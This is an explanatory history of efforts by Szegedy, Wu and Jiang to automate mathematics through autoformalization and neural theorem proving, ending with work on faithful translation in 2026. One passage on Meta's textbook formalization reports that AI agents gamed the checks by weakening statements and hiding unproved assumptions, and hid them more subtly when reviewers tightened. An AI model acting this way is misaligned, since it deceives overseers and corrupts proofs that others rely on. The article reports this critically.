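# Albert Q. Jiang, Yuhuai Wu and Christian Szegedy: the attempt to build an automated mathematician

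## 2019–2021: Szegedy's plan for a machine mathematician, and who joined it

Albert Q. Jiang, Yuhuai (Tony) Wu and Christian Szegedy are computer scientists who worked in the early 2020s on building a machine that can do mathematics. They tried to teach a computer to read mathematics as people write it, restate it in a language that a computer can check, and prove theorems in that language. Szegedy set out the plan in 2019 at Google Research, and Wu later joined his team there. Jiang was a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, not a Google employee.

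Wu, Jiang, Szegedy and colleagues wrote *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022). Otherwise, Wu was the link between the other two, and his online publication list includes some papers with Szegedy and others with Jiang. Szegedy came to the subject from computer vision. According to the announcement for his later talk, *AI for automating mathematics*, he discovered adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them) and designed Inception, a widely used image-recognition network.

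### Formal proof and the translation problem

Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians, so they leave out whatever a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, written in a language that a computer can check. People or machines write formal proofs in a program called a proof assistant, which also checks them. The two proof assistants relevant here are Lean and Isabelle/HOL. According to the Isabelle project, Isabelle/HOL grew out of work at Cambridge and the Technical University of Munich.

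Take the equation a + b + c = c + a + b, which holds for any three real numbers and which Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *INT*, used as an illustration. One way to write it in Lean is:

```lean
example (a b c : ℝ) : a + b + c = c + a + b := by
  rw [add_comm (a + b) c, ← add_assoc]
```

The first line is the statement and the second is the proof. In Lean, a + b + c means (a + b) + c, so the statement needs a proof. The rule `add_comm` swaps the two parts of the outer sum, giving c + (a + b). Then `add_assoc`, applied in reverse, moves the brackets to give (c + a) + b, which matches the other side.

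Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary written mathematics into such a language. A faithful translation means what the original means, and proof checking cannot establish that. If a translator wrote ℕ, the natural numbers, where the original meant ℝ, the reals, Lean would still accept the proof. The theorem would be true, but it would not be the one stated in English.

Translating proofs into formal language by hand is slow. According to Szegedy's 2019 paper *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took more than 20 person-years. The computer scientist John McCarthy had proposed in 1961 that computers check mathematical proofs, and doctoral theses in 1990 and 2004 tried to automate the translation. Szegedy judged that none of this work had produced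 even a partly useful system.

Most mathematicians did not feel they needed a machine's help. Michael Harris of Columbia University said in Quanta Magazine's *How Close Are Computers to Automating Mathematical Reasoning?* (2020) that by the time he had recast a question for a theorem prover, he would have solved it himself. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had moved from pure mathematics to proof assistants, said in the same article that computers had never solved a hard problem on their own and that his colleagues would not take an interest until they did. Autoformalization would answer Harris's complaint because the machine would do the recasting, but answering Buzzard's would also require the machine to prove theorems.

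### Why Szegedy wanted a machine that reads

Szegedy's ultimate goal was general reasoning, and he chose mathematics as the way to reach it. He argued that anything one can specify precisely can be treated as mathematics, including whether a program is correct, whether a chip meets its design, and what follows from a physical model. He concluded that a machine that could learn to reason in virtually any area of mathematics could probably learn any precisely stated scientific discipline. He did not count excellence in one area as evidence of general reasoning, because human mathematics consists of many loosely connected fields with their own styles of argument.

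The condition "once somebody had stated it precisely" is important because most questions outside mathematics are not stated precisely, and making them precise may be the hard part. This is one reason Szegedy cared so much about translation. A system that could only reason would need people to formalize each new field for it.

He accepted that leaving out natural language would make the system simpler to build, but gave two further reasons to include it. First, a prover needs a wide range of statements for practice and testing, and people had formalized only a tiny part of mathematics. Second, a system left to invent its own definitions would produce what he called "alien mathematics", which would be very hard for anyone to decipher.

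The obvious counterexample was AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that had mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without using human games. Szegedy admired it and thought its search method was promising for proof. But in a game, the opponent supplies the next problem, and the result shows who did better. A machine proving theorems has no comparable way to determine which ones are worth proving. It would need a definition of an interesting theorem, and since nobody had one, the safest substitute was human mathematics as a whole.

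His own group's results fit this picture fairly well. In a conference talk, *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*, Szegedy (2020) reported on DeepHOL, a neural prover for the proof assistant HOL Light. After training on human proofs, it proved 50% of the theorems in a library of basic results and multivariate analysis. A version that learned by trial and error, without human proofs, reached 56%, and a combination of the two reached 60%. The version trained without human proofs still practised only on theorem statements written by people.

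Quanta Magazine described another experiment, in which Szegedy's group had a language model generate thousands of conjectures. Only about 13% were both provable and absent from the database, and even those were not necessarily interesting.

Finally, Szegedy argued that proving and translating would improve each other. Written proofs skip steps, and a better prover can fill larger gaps, so the system can translate more of the literature. Each successful translation gives the prover another human theorem to learn from. He concluded that one system learning both skills would be easier to build than a system for either alone.

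### The proposed machine

The simplest design would pair a translator with a prover. The translator would propose several formal versions of a sentence, the prover would try to prove or refute each, and the system would learn from those that turned out to be true and nontrivial. Szegedy thought this design was too fragile. Mathematical text depends on context that may be many pages away or in another book, authors use the same notation in slightly different senses, and papers contain plain errors that a human reader corrects without noticing.

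His alternative did not ask the translator for a formal statement at all. It asked for a rough location. Neural networks commonly represent an item as an embedding, a list of *n* numbers that one can picture as a point in space, and training can place items of similar meaning close together. Szegedy's machine has three networks that share such a space:

- The embedding network *e* takes a formal statement *s* and gives its point, *e*(*s*). Its training could come from premise selection, the task of picking from a large library the few known facts that a proof step needs.
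- The approximate translator *a* takes a picture *p* of a page and gives a point *a*(*p*). The aim is *a*(*p*) ≈ *e*(*t*(*p*)), where *t*(*p*) is the correct formal version of the page, which nobody has written yet.
- The guide *g* takes a true statement and a target point, and estimates which reasoning step, applied with which other known theorems, would lead closer to the target.

The machine first turns many pages into target points. It then starts from theorems it has already proved and applies reasoning steps guided by *g*, each of which yields another true statement. When a nontrivial statement *s* lands near a target *a*(*p*), the machine records *s* as the translation of page *p*. It retrains *a* on the new pair, updates *e* and *g* with the results of the exploration, and repeats the process.

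Early on, *g* would almost never hit a target, so it would have little to learn from. Szegedy borrowed a technique from robotics called hindsight experience replay, which treats the place where a chain of steps ends as if it had been the goal. This turns every failed search into an example of a successful one.

The design is attractive because the machine only reaches statements that are already true, so it never has to prove its guesses. It can also tolerate some bad translations, because exploration may still lead close to the right statement. But the machine could record a different true statement as the translation and train on the mistake. For example, if the page contains a + b + c = c + a + b, the exploration might reach a + b + c = b + c + a, which is also true and probably very close to the original.

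Szegedy knew this, and called filtering candidates one of the weakest points of his proposal. He suggested rejecting statements that can be proved without the results the page cites, statements of suspicious length, and statements that don't resemble the original when translated back into prose. None of these checks would reliably catch the wrong equation above.

The other weak point was getting started, because the translator *a* needs some matched pairs of prose and formal text to begin learning, and hardly any existed. A book on the Kepler proof had a few hundred. Szegedy proposed beginning with little more than a dictionary that matched mathematical words to fewer than a thousand formal definitions, and having simple programs turn formal statements into clumsy but readable prose for extra training. He wrote that it was "highly uncertain" how much of this would be enough to start the loop.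 The 2019 paper is a proposal and reports no trial of the whole machine.

He listed four ways in which an autoformalization system could fail:

1. The first translator is too weak to start the loop of improvement.
2. The filter is too lax, so the system trains on its own mistranslations and gets steadily worse.
3. The translator produces mostly false statements that nothing can verify, and learning slows to a stop.
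4. The system masters one area of mathematics and cannot cross into the next.

The exploring machine was his attempt to make these less likely, and he did not think he had ruled them out.

### What he expected to happen

The paper is unusually willing to commit itself. Five of its expectations are definite enough to check.

- **Timing.** Szegedy wrote that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning within the next decade, so by about 2029, and that the best chance of getting there was to build a superhuman mathematician first. He later brought the date forward.
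- **Direct translation.** Going straight from prose to formal statements would be "brittle, hard to engineer and unlikely to work". Within three years, language models were doing it for a useful share of competition problems.
- **Images.** Pictures of pages would make a better input than text, since mathematics relies on formulas and diagrams and human readers work from the same pages.
- **Higher-order logic.** The best starting point would be a proof assistant of the HOL family (HOL Light, HOL4 or Isabelle), whose logic lets one make statements about all functions or all propositions as well as all numbers. These systems had large libraries and, unlike some rivals, reasoned in the same classical way as most textbooks. Lean was gaining popularity but had no significant library yet.
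- **Learning both skills.** A system that learns to prove and to translate together would be easier to build than one that learns either alone.

Szegedy was more confident in some of these than in others. He only mildly preferred HOL, since he thought any sufficiently expressive system with a proven record would do and that the choice mattered only at the start. His case for images fits poorly with his own remark that training on huge bodies of text had been the key to recent progress in language processing. In the 2020 talk he still recommended images, but the first of his forward-looking ideas was now to train large models on all available mathematics, formal and informal. His reading list included GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI had just released.

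In the introduction to the 2019 paper, Szegedy wrote of surpassing humans, but in the conclusion he promised a "human level mathematical reasoning engine" that could lead to superhuman ones. The version he published with Springer in 2020 was more cautious, claiming only that autoformalization "could enable" such an engine within the decade. Harris quoted that wording in Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* and asked whether there is any single human level to reach. That is a fair question, but the 2019 paper suggests an answer. Szegedy asked there whether a machine could ever reason as well as the best humans in the world in most established areas of mathematics, which is a high and fairly clear standard. For comparison, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers, who was not sceptical about machine mathematics, expected computers to out-reason mathematicians by 2099.

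### Wu and Jiang

The phrase "automated mathematician" is Wu's. On the web page he kept until about 2023, he wrote that his main interest was building machines that can reason, starting with mathematics and aiming for an automated mathematician. The biography for his Cambridge talk, *Neural Sequence Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, describes much the same goal, a machine that can automate mathematics. On a later page, as a co-founder of the AI company xAI, he kept the interest in reasoning machines but dropped the sentence about mathematics. Szegedy wrote of a "super-human mathematician" and of "artificial mathematicians", while the title of Jiang's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Language models for verifiable mathematical automation*, describes a more modest goal.

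Wu's reasons were close to Szegedy's. In Quanta Magazine's *To Teach Computers Math, Researchers Merge AI Approaches* (2023), he explained that the internet is full of mathematics in ordinary language, but a machine cannot learn from it by trial and error because nothing checks its attempts. Proof assistants can check them, but provide little material to train on. "We need some kind of bridge," he said, and autoformalization was meant to provide one.

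Wu and Jiang's first joint paper dealt with the shortage of data differently, by generating more. Both were then at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, where Wu was a doctoral student. INT, which they released in 2020 as joint first authors, generates theorems about equalities and inequalities. It starts with a trivial statement, such as a = a, and changes it one rule at a time. In their worked example, regrouping a sum gives a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c. Swapping a and b on the right changes that side to (b + a) + c. The generator then weakens "equals" to "is at least", and adds d to the left side and e to the right on the condition that d ≥ e. The resulting exercise is to prove that a + (b + c) + d ≥ b + a + c + e, given d ≥ e. The steps used to build the exercise also provide its proof.

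Because the supply of theorems was endless, Wu and colleagues could test whether a prover copes with theorems unlike those in its training, which had been hard to study with small libraries. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on theorems that used only certain sequences of rules, and tested them on theorems that used other sequences. With 100 sequences in training, the transformers proved 93.2% of theorems with familiar sequences and 10.0% of those with unfamiliar ones. With 5,000 sequences, the figures were 93.7% and 91.8%. Each experiment used about 1.5 million generated problems, so the gain came from more varied problems rather than a larger number of them.

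That result is relevant to Szegedy's argument, though the paper does not make the connection. A generator can produce any number of theorems, but their variety is limited by the rules its designers give it, and INT's rules cover only a small part of algebra. Books contain the wider variety of human mathematics. Synthetic theorems still helped somewhat outside that part of algebra. When Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI used INT-style theorems for 1% of their training data, their prover completed 2.3% more proofs in Metamath, a human-written library.

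Jiang then began a doctorate at Cambridge, advised by Mateja Jamnik and Wenda Li. Li and Wu had already written *IsarStep* together in 2020, with Lei Yu of DeepMind and Lawrence Paulson of Cambridge. The paper introduced a test of mathematical reasoning built from the largest repository of human-written formal proofs. In 2021 Jiang, Li, Wu and Jesse Michael Han followed it with LISA, short for "Language models of ISAbelle proofs". According to the summary in Jiang's *Selected publications*, they built an environment in which a program can work through an Isabelle proof step by step, and used it to extract 183,000 lemmas and theorems from Isabelle's standard library and the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large public collection. Language models trained on this material could prove some of the Archive's theorems.

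Jiang released the extraction tool as *PISA (Portal to ISAbelle)*, along with a set-up for testing other provers. He and Wu now had a large body of formal mathematics, in a proof assistant of the family Szegedy had recommended, and a way to test a language model's proof steps in Isabelle. But LISA's models learned from proofs that people had written in Isabelle, and could not use the mathematics in ordinary books and papers.

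## 2022: Language models translate competition problems into formal statements

In May 2022 Wu, Jiang, Szegedy and four colleagues showed in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* that a large language model could translate some competition problems into Isabelle after seeing only a few examples. Their method did not need the specially trained networks or target points of Szegedy's 2019 design.

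### Translation by example

The researchers tried Codex, which OpenAI had trained largely on computer code, and PaLM, a family of general language models from Google. They used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few worked examples for the model to follow. Each example gave a problem in English and its statement in Isabelle/HOL, and the prompt ended with a new problem for the model to translate. Many competition problems ask for a number, so the researchers added the answer to the question to make a statement that could be proved. The models translated only the statements, and another program handled the proofs.

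The researchers first compared the models by measuring how much the wording of their output overlapped with formal versions written by people. Larger versions of PaLM did better than smaller ones, and Codex did best. But two formal statements can share nearly all their symbols and mean different things, so the researchers also read a sample of Codex's translations.

One success was a problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It asks for a proof that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. Codex wrote:

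```isabelle
theorem
  fixes f :: "nat ⇒ nat"
  assumes "∀ n. f (f n) = n + 1987"
  shows False
```

The second line introduces f as a function from natural numbers to natural numbers, which in Isabelle include 0. The third is the assumption that f has the forbidden property, and the last is the claim that this leads to a contradiction. The English contains neither "assume" nor "contradiction". Codex had to recast "there is no function" in a form that suits Isabelle, and did so correctly.

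In one of the failures, the problem was to show that a linear function f with f(6) − f(2) = 12 also satisfies f(12) − f(2) = 30. At school, a linear function is any function whose graph is a straight line, so f(x) = ax + b. Codex assumed that f was "linear" instead of writing out this form. But Isabelle's library uses the stricter definition from linear algebra, which requires f(0) = 0 and so excludes functions such as f(x) = 3x + 1.

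Codex perfectly translated 38 (25.3%) of the 150 problems sampled from MATH, a public collection of competition problems. With a sample that small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from a fifth to a third. The most common fault, as in the linear-function example, was failing to match an English term to the right formal concept. Codex also left out assumptions, applied functions wrongly, made syntax or type errors, and relied on definitions that Isabelle did not have.

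Human judges make mistakes with these translations too. The paper lists a problem about Annie and Barbara among its examples of perfect translations, but the formal version is false.

### Training a prover on imperfect translations

A translator that is wrong three times out of four would be useless for checking a mathematician's work. Wu and colleagues used it to make exercises for a prover instead. Their prover combined a language model with Isabelle's automated tools, and had already trained on proofs written by people. They improved it by expert iteration, which means training a prover on the proofs it has just found and then searching again:

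1. Codex translated 3,908 problems from MATH. Isabelle accepted 3,363 of the translations as well formed.
2. The prover searched for proofs of these statements and found 782.
3. The researchers trained the prover on the new proofs and repeated the search. This time it proved 1,011.
4. They trained it once more on the larger set.

They tested each version on miniF2F, a benchmark of school and olympiad problems with formal statements written by people. The prover solved 73 of the 244 test problems (29.9%) before the extra training, 83 (34.0%) after the first round and 86 (35.2%) after the second. The previous record was 29.6%, about 72 problems. The second round added only three problems, too few to say much about what further rounds would have done.

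The mistranslations did not spoil the training because the prover learned from proofs that Isabelle had checked, and these were correct even when the theorem was not the one intended. In the linear function example, the stricter definition gives f(x) = cx, so 4c = 12, c = 3 and f(12) − f(2) = 10c = 30. This is still a reasonable algebra exercise, though not quite the one in the book. If a mistranslation made a statement false, the prover normally found no proof, so the statement used some computing time but never entered the training data.

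Contradictory assumptions are a worse problem, because anything follows from them. If a translation assumes both x > 0 and x < 0, a prover can prove the statement from the contradiction alone, and it learns little except to look for contradictions. The improvement on miniF2F suggests that such cases did not dominate.

The researchers improved only the prover and never retrained Codex, the translator, so the loop of worsening mistranslations that Szegedy had feared could not arise. For the same reason, the experiment supports only half of his argument that translating and proving would strengthen each other. It showed that translation helped the prover, but nobody had yet shown the reverse.

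The paper showed that direct translation from prose could work, which Szegedy had thought unlikely. It also showed that his pictures of pages were unnecessary, at least for short problems that make sense on their own. The lack of matched pairs of prose and formal text mattered much less than he had feared, since a model could learn each language separately. Codex had learned code from GitHub and written mathematics from the internet, and needed only a few examples to connect them (Quanta Magazine, 2023).

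### How the Lean community took it

Autoformalization was still an obscure topic. In March 2021, duck_master (2021), a user of the Lean community's forum, searched the forum for it and found little beyond some discussion of Szegedy's paper, according to the thread *autoformalization?*. Two days after the 2022 paper came out, Jason Rute (2022) wrote in another thread, *Paper*, that autoformalization was "a really hard task" and that the authors had made progress on certain kinds of self-contained problem. He described the result as "pleasantly surprising", though not shocking, for people in AI.

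Rute saw the practical value in the exercises. Stanislas Polu and colleagues at OpenAI had already improved a prover by assembling a set of formal problems by hand, and a language model could now supply them. Rute also noted that nothing in the work seemed specific to Isabelle, which counts against Szegedy's mild preference for the HOL family. He later told Quanta Magazine that he was amazed by how little the authors had needed to do, because the models "had this natural ability".

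### MMA: working backwards from formal libraries

Few-shot prompting works best when the examples resemble the new problem, which is easy to arrange for school algebra and hard for mathematics as a whole. The alternative is to train a model on many pairs of matching English and formal statements. In *Multi-language Diversity Benefits Autoformalization*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Jiang, Li and Jamnik made such pairs by having a language model translate formal statements into English, which is called informalization.

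Informalization, translating a formal statement into English, is easier than formalization because the formal statement already contains all the information. A textbook might say that the two roots of x² − 3x + 2 = 0, x₁ and x₂, sum to 3. The formal version must add that x₁ ≠ x₂, since otherwise both could equal 1 and sum to 2. A model translating into English can drop this condition and still be understood, but a model translating into formal language has to detect that it is missing. The 2022 paper found a large gap between the two directions, with Codex informalizing 76% of 38 statements more or less correctly. On 371 university-level exercises, Zhangir Azerbayev and colleagues measured success rates of 62.3% for informalization and 13.4% for formalization.

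Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 translate into English about 244,000 statements from Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs and 88,000 from Lean's mathematical library, mathlib. This cost roughly $3,500 and produced 332,000 pairs of formal and English statements, which they called MMA (Multi-language Mathematical Autoformalization). They checked 200 pairs by hand and found that GPT-4 had translated 81 of the 100 Isabelle statements and 67 of the 100 Lean statements correctly. Its most common error was confusing one concept with another. In one lemma, for instance, it took the type `eint` to be the integers with both positive and negative infinity added, but the library adds only positive infinity.

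These errors do less damage than one might expect, because the English is the input in training and the formal statement, which comes from a checked library, is the output. The model is therefore always trained to produce genuine formal mathematics, though sometimes from a slightly wrong English sentence.

The researchers trained two open models, Meta's LLaMA 33B and the much smaller Mistral 7B, on the pairs. Two experts then rated translations of 100 problems for each model and language without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the share that needed no correction or only a trivial one.

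| Model | Translating into | Trained on that language only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 33B | Isabelle | 6% | 18% |
| LLaMA 33B | Lean | 10% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | Isabelle | 20% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | Lean | 26% | 31% |

Without this training, both models scored 0% and mostly answered in LaTeX or Python. Training on both formal languages improved results in each compared with training on one alone, even though the total amount of training was the same. The 2022 result came from a far larger model on easier problems, so 29–31% from a small open model was progress, but an expert still had to repair most of the statements.

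The experiment also showed that compiling, which means that the proof assistant accepts a statement as well formed, is weak evidence that the statement is useful. On miniF2F problems, 36% of the statements compiled after training on Isabelle alone, against 24% after training on both languages, yet the experts found the statements from training on both languages more useful. Isabelle accepts a statement that doesn't specify whether a variable is an integer, a real number or something else, and the Isabelle-only training had led to many of these.

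Jiang and colleagues would have liked to use one model for both directions and let each direction improve the other over many rounds, but GPT-4 belonged to OpenAI and they had no way to train it.

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for Lean, which was modelled on AlphaZero. Wu and colleagues had trained their prover with 3,908 translated problems, while AlphaProof trained on millions, searching for proofs and learning from what it found. For the hardest problems, it also generated millions of variants of the question and practised on those before answering.

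At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest problem in the competition. Together with a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, which handled the geometry, it earned a silver medallist's score, the first medal-level result by an AI. The systems needed several days of computing, while contestants get nine hours.

This is close to the simple pairing of translator and prover that Szegedy described in 2019 and thought too fragile. It worked because it could tolerate translation errors in the training problems. DeepMind had people translate the competition problems into Lean by hand because errors there were not acceptable.

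### Faithful translation in 2026

A mistranslated theorem can do more harm than a mistranslated exercise because it can mislead anyone who relies on it. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao described a small example in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026). A project on the prime number theorem needed an inequality, and AlphaProof quickly proved the wrong one. Another AI tool, GitHub Copilot, had written the formal statement in Lean using division of natural numbers, which discards the remainder, so 3/2 became 1 and n^(3/2) became n^1. Tao blamed himself for not reviewing the statement carefully enough.

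He thought a person writing the proof might have noticed that it was suspiciously easy. He also expected the project to correct such errors eventually, because a wrong lemma fails when someone tries to use it for the next step. An error in the final theorem would not be caught this way, because no later step uses it.

Meta faced the problem on a much larger scale. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) described a system in which thousands of AI agents translated 26 textbooks into Lean. The system produced about 500,000 lines of code, and the researchers counted 2,855 of the books' 4,007 statements (71%) as successfully formalized. Three language models judged whether each statement was faithful. Human experts inspected one book and broadly agreed with the models' judgments.

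The code compiled, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* later described the work as "riddled with errors". Rammal and colleagues had themselves seen such errors arise when their agents got past the checks by weakening statements and hiding unproved assumptions deep in the code. When the reviewers became stricter, the agents hid the assumptions more subtly. Sometimes an agent gave a difficult foundational object, such as a manifold, an oversimplified definition, and every later theorem about manifolds relied on that definition. This is closer to what Szegedy feared than anything in the 2022 experiment, because the system was building on its mistakes, although it was not training on them.

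Other groups besides Meta had this problem. Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) audited their own textbook formalization and the output of two other systems, RepoProver and M2F. They found theorems that had passed Lean's check but were missing parts, had extra assumptions that weakened the result, or covered only special cases.

Meta's next steps suggest that the group took the problem seriously. In slides from June, Meta (2026) said it planned to work with Lean experts on faithfulness and "anti-cheating". In November, *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 341 tasks from advanced mathematics. Mathematicians had written and audited every target statement, and the AI had to supply the proof and any supporting theory.

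In October, Scott Armstrong (2026) wrote in *Autoformalization is now very easy* that formalizing research mathematics had gone from possible to easy in six months. He and his collaborators had formalized a 145-page paper of his in about 36 hours. Later that month, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warned in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that rushing to formalize everything could do "lasting damage" if people did it badly.

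Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguished two tasks that are both called "autoformalization". The first is to find a proof that Lean accepts for a statement already known to be faithful. The second is to translate a whole text, including its arguments, without changing its meaning. They proved that no algorithm can do the second in general, because resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. They also found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not match the written proof it accompanies.

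The impossibility result concerns every possible text, so it does not prevent a translator from handling nearly all real papers. The Navier–Stokes example is more useful in practice. A formal proof that takes a different route from the written one can still establish the theorem, provided the statement is faithful, but it does not show that the written argument is sound.

In November, Kevin Buzzard explained on his Xena blog, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), how to interpret a claim that Lean has checked a proof. He advised first asking whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. As an example, he gave a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c whenever n ≥ 3. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it looks right and compiles.

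In October OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw a Lean file beside a paper could easily assume so. In one of these papers OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper, so Lean's check does not establish the conjecture.

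Next, someone should run the code to check that it compiles. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines. He declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores, on which it compiled.

Comparing statements requires someone who can read Lean. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, was published for working mathematicians that same month. It therefore teaches them to read formal statements before explaining how to have an AI write the proofs. For some theorems, though, reading the statement is a large job. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions,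 and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought that by far the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it. The theorem is so intricate that a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false and impossible to prove. Tao's inequality was too simple for a proof to provide such evidence.

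## 2022–2023: Language models and automated provers share the work of proof

A translated statement still needs a proof. In 2022 and 2023 Jiang, Wu and their colleagues built three systems that used both language models and automated theorem provers, an older kind of software. These provers search for proofs by fixed rules, usually in first-order logic, which cannot directly express claims about all functions or all propositions. They can often prove a small goal in seconds but rarely find a long proof that needs a plan.

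In 2019 Szegedy had expected to manage without automated provers, and he called most earlier work on first-order proving "relatively irrelevant" to his proposal. He thought a strong enough neural network could run the proof assistant by itself, but nobody had such a network in 2022.

### Thor: learning when to call the hammer

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *Thor* that language models were very bad at premise selection, or choosing which earlier facts to cite in a proof step. Their model's steps moved the proof forward 28.2% of the time when they cited no earlier facts, but 1.9% of the time when they did. The model could not memorize the more than 200,000 theorems in Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, and its input had room for only a few thousand characters.

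Isabelle already had a tool for this job, a hammer called Sledgehammer. It works in three steps:

1. It picks a few hundred facts from the library that look relevant to the goal.
2. It translates the goal and these facts into a simpler logic and passes them to several automated provers.
3. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer notes which facts the proof used and rebuilds it inside Isabelle, so nobody has to trust the outside prover.

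Thor is a language model that has learned when to call Sledgehammer. The researchers took proofs from Isabelle's libraries and replaced each step that Sledgehammer could do with a marker for calling it. For example, one proof that √2 is irrational reaches 2b² = a² and concludes that a is even. The original proof justifies this by naming two library facts, but in Thor's training data the marker replaces that justification. After training, the model writes the other steps itself and produces the marker where it predicts that Sledgehammer will succeed.

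The researchers tested Thor on PISA, a set of theorems held back from the Archive. The language model alone proved 39.0% of them and Sledgehammer alone 25.7%. At least one of the two proved 48.8%. Thor proved 57.0%, so for about one theorem in twelve it needed both tools in the same proof. One of these theorems is that deleting the largest element of a non-empty search tree reduces its size by one. The model set up an induction with a suitable rule and simplified the cases, and Sledgehammer proved the difficult one.

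On miniF2F, Thor raised the language model's score from 24.2% to 29.9%, just above OpenAI's record, which had taken several rounds of expert iteration. In the same month, Wu and colleagues improved Thor with translated problems. Wu, but not Szegedy, was an author of *Thor*.

### Magnushammer: learning which facts to use

Thor still relied on Sledgehammer's own filter to choose the facts, which used hand-written rules and fairly simple machine learning. *Magnushammer* (Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2023) replaced that filter with a transformer. Jiang, Wu and Szegedy all co-authored this paper, as they had the 2022 paper on translating statements.

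A typical point in an Isabelle proof has 30,000 to 50,000 available facts. Magnushammer turns the current goal and every fact into embeddings and keeps the 1,024 facts closest to the goal. This step is fast because the system can compute the facts' embeddings in advance. A slower stage then processes each of the 1,024 facts together with the goal and ranks them again. The system then tries dozens of Isabelle's tactics, which are built-in commands for routine reasoning, with the top fact, the top two, the top four and so on. It succeeds if any combination completes the proof within two seconds.

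Magnushammer proved 59.5% of 1,000 PISA theorems in a single step of this kind, against 38.3% for Sledgehammer. On miniF2F the figures were 34.0% and 20.9%. The Thor paper reported only 25.7% for Sledgehammer on PISA, so single-step results from the two papers are not directly comparable. Replacing Sledgehammer with Magnushammer inside Thor is an easier test to interpret, and it raised Thor's score from 57.0% to 71.0% on PISA and from 29.9% to 37.3% on miniF2F.

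Magnushammer's first stage closely resembles the embedding network *e* of Szegedy's 2019 machine, and both were designed to learn from premise selection. But Szegedy wanted to use the embeddings as targets for translation, while Magnushammer uses them only to look up facts.

Magnushammer also reduced the need for outside provers, since it sends a list of facts directly to Isabelle's tactics. Sledgehammer had generated three quarters of Magnushammer's 4.4 million training examples, but adding these to the human proofs raised a smaller version's score only from 54.0% to 56.3%.

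### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

Thor and Magnushammer learned from formal proofs, so they could not use the far larger number of proofs written in ordinary language. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) presented a way to use them. Jiang had the idea and ran the experiments, while Wu and Guillaume Lample of Meta directed the project. Szegedy commented on an early draft but was not an author.

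The method takes a problem in English and a formal statement of it that people have already written. For example, the first problem of the first International Mathematical Olympiad, in 1959, asks for a proof that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is irreducible for every natural number n, meaning that the greatest common divisor (gcd) of the top and bottom is 1.

**Draft.** Minerva, a Google language model trained on mathematical text, wrote an informal proof using Euclid's algorithm:

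- 21n + 4 = 1·(14n + 3) + (7n + 1)
- 14n + 3 = 2·(7n + 1) + 1

Any number that divides both 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 must also divide 7n + 1, by the first line. It must then divide 1, by the second line.

**Sketch.** Codex, which had seen three worked examples in its prompt, turned the draft into a formal proof sketch. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```isabelle
theorem
  fixes n :: nat                                  (* for any natural number n *)
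  shows "gcd (21*n + 4) (14*n + 3) = 1"           (* the goal *)
proof -
  have c0: "21*n + 4 = 1*(14*n + 3) + 7*n + 1"    (* gap 1 *)
  have c1: "14*n + 3 = 2*(7*n + 1) + 1"           (* gap 2 *)
  have c2: "gcd (7*n + 1) 1 = 1"                  (* gap 3 *)
  have c3: "gcd (21*n + 4) (14*n + 3) = 1"        (* gap 4 *)
  show ?thesis                                    (* gap 5 *)
qed
```

Each `have` line states an intermediate claim without proving it. Codex also copied the matching sentence from the draft into a comment above each part of the sketch. These comments are omitted here.

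**Prove.** The system tried 11 standard tactics on each gap and called Sledgehammer if they all failed. The tactics closed every gap except the fourth, where the proof must derive the gcd from the two equations. Sledgehammer closed that one using about ten facts that weren't in the sketch, including the rule that adding a multiple of one number to the other leaves their gcd unchanged.

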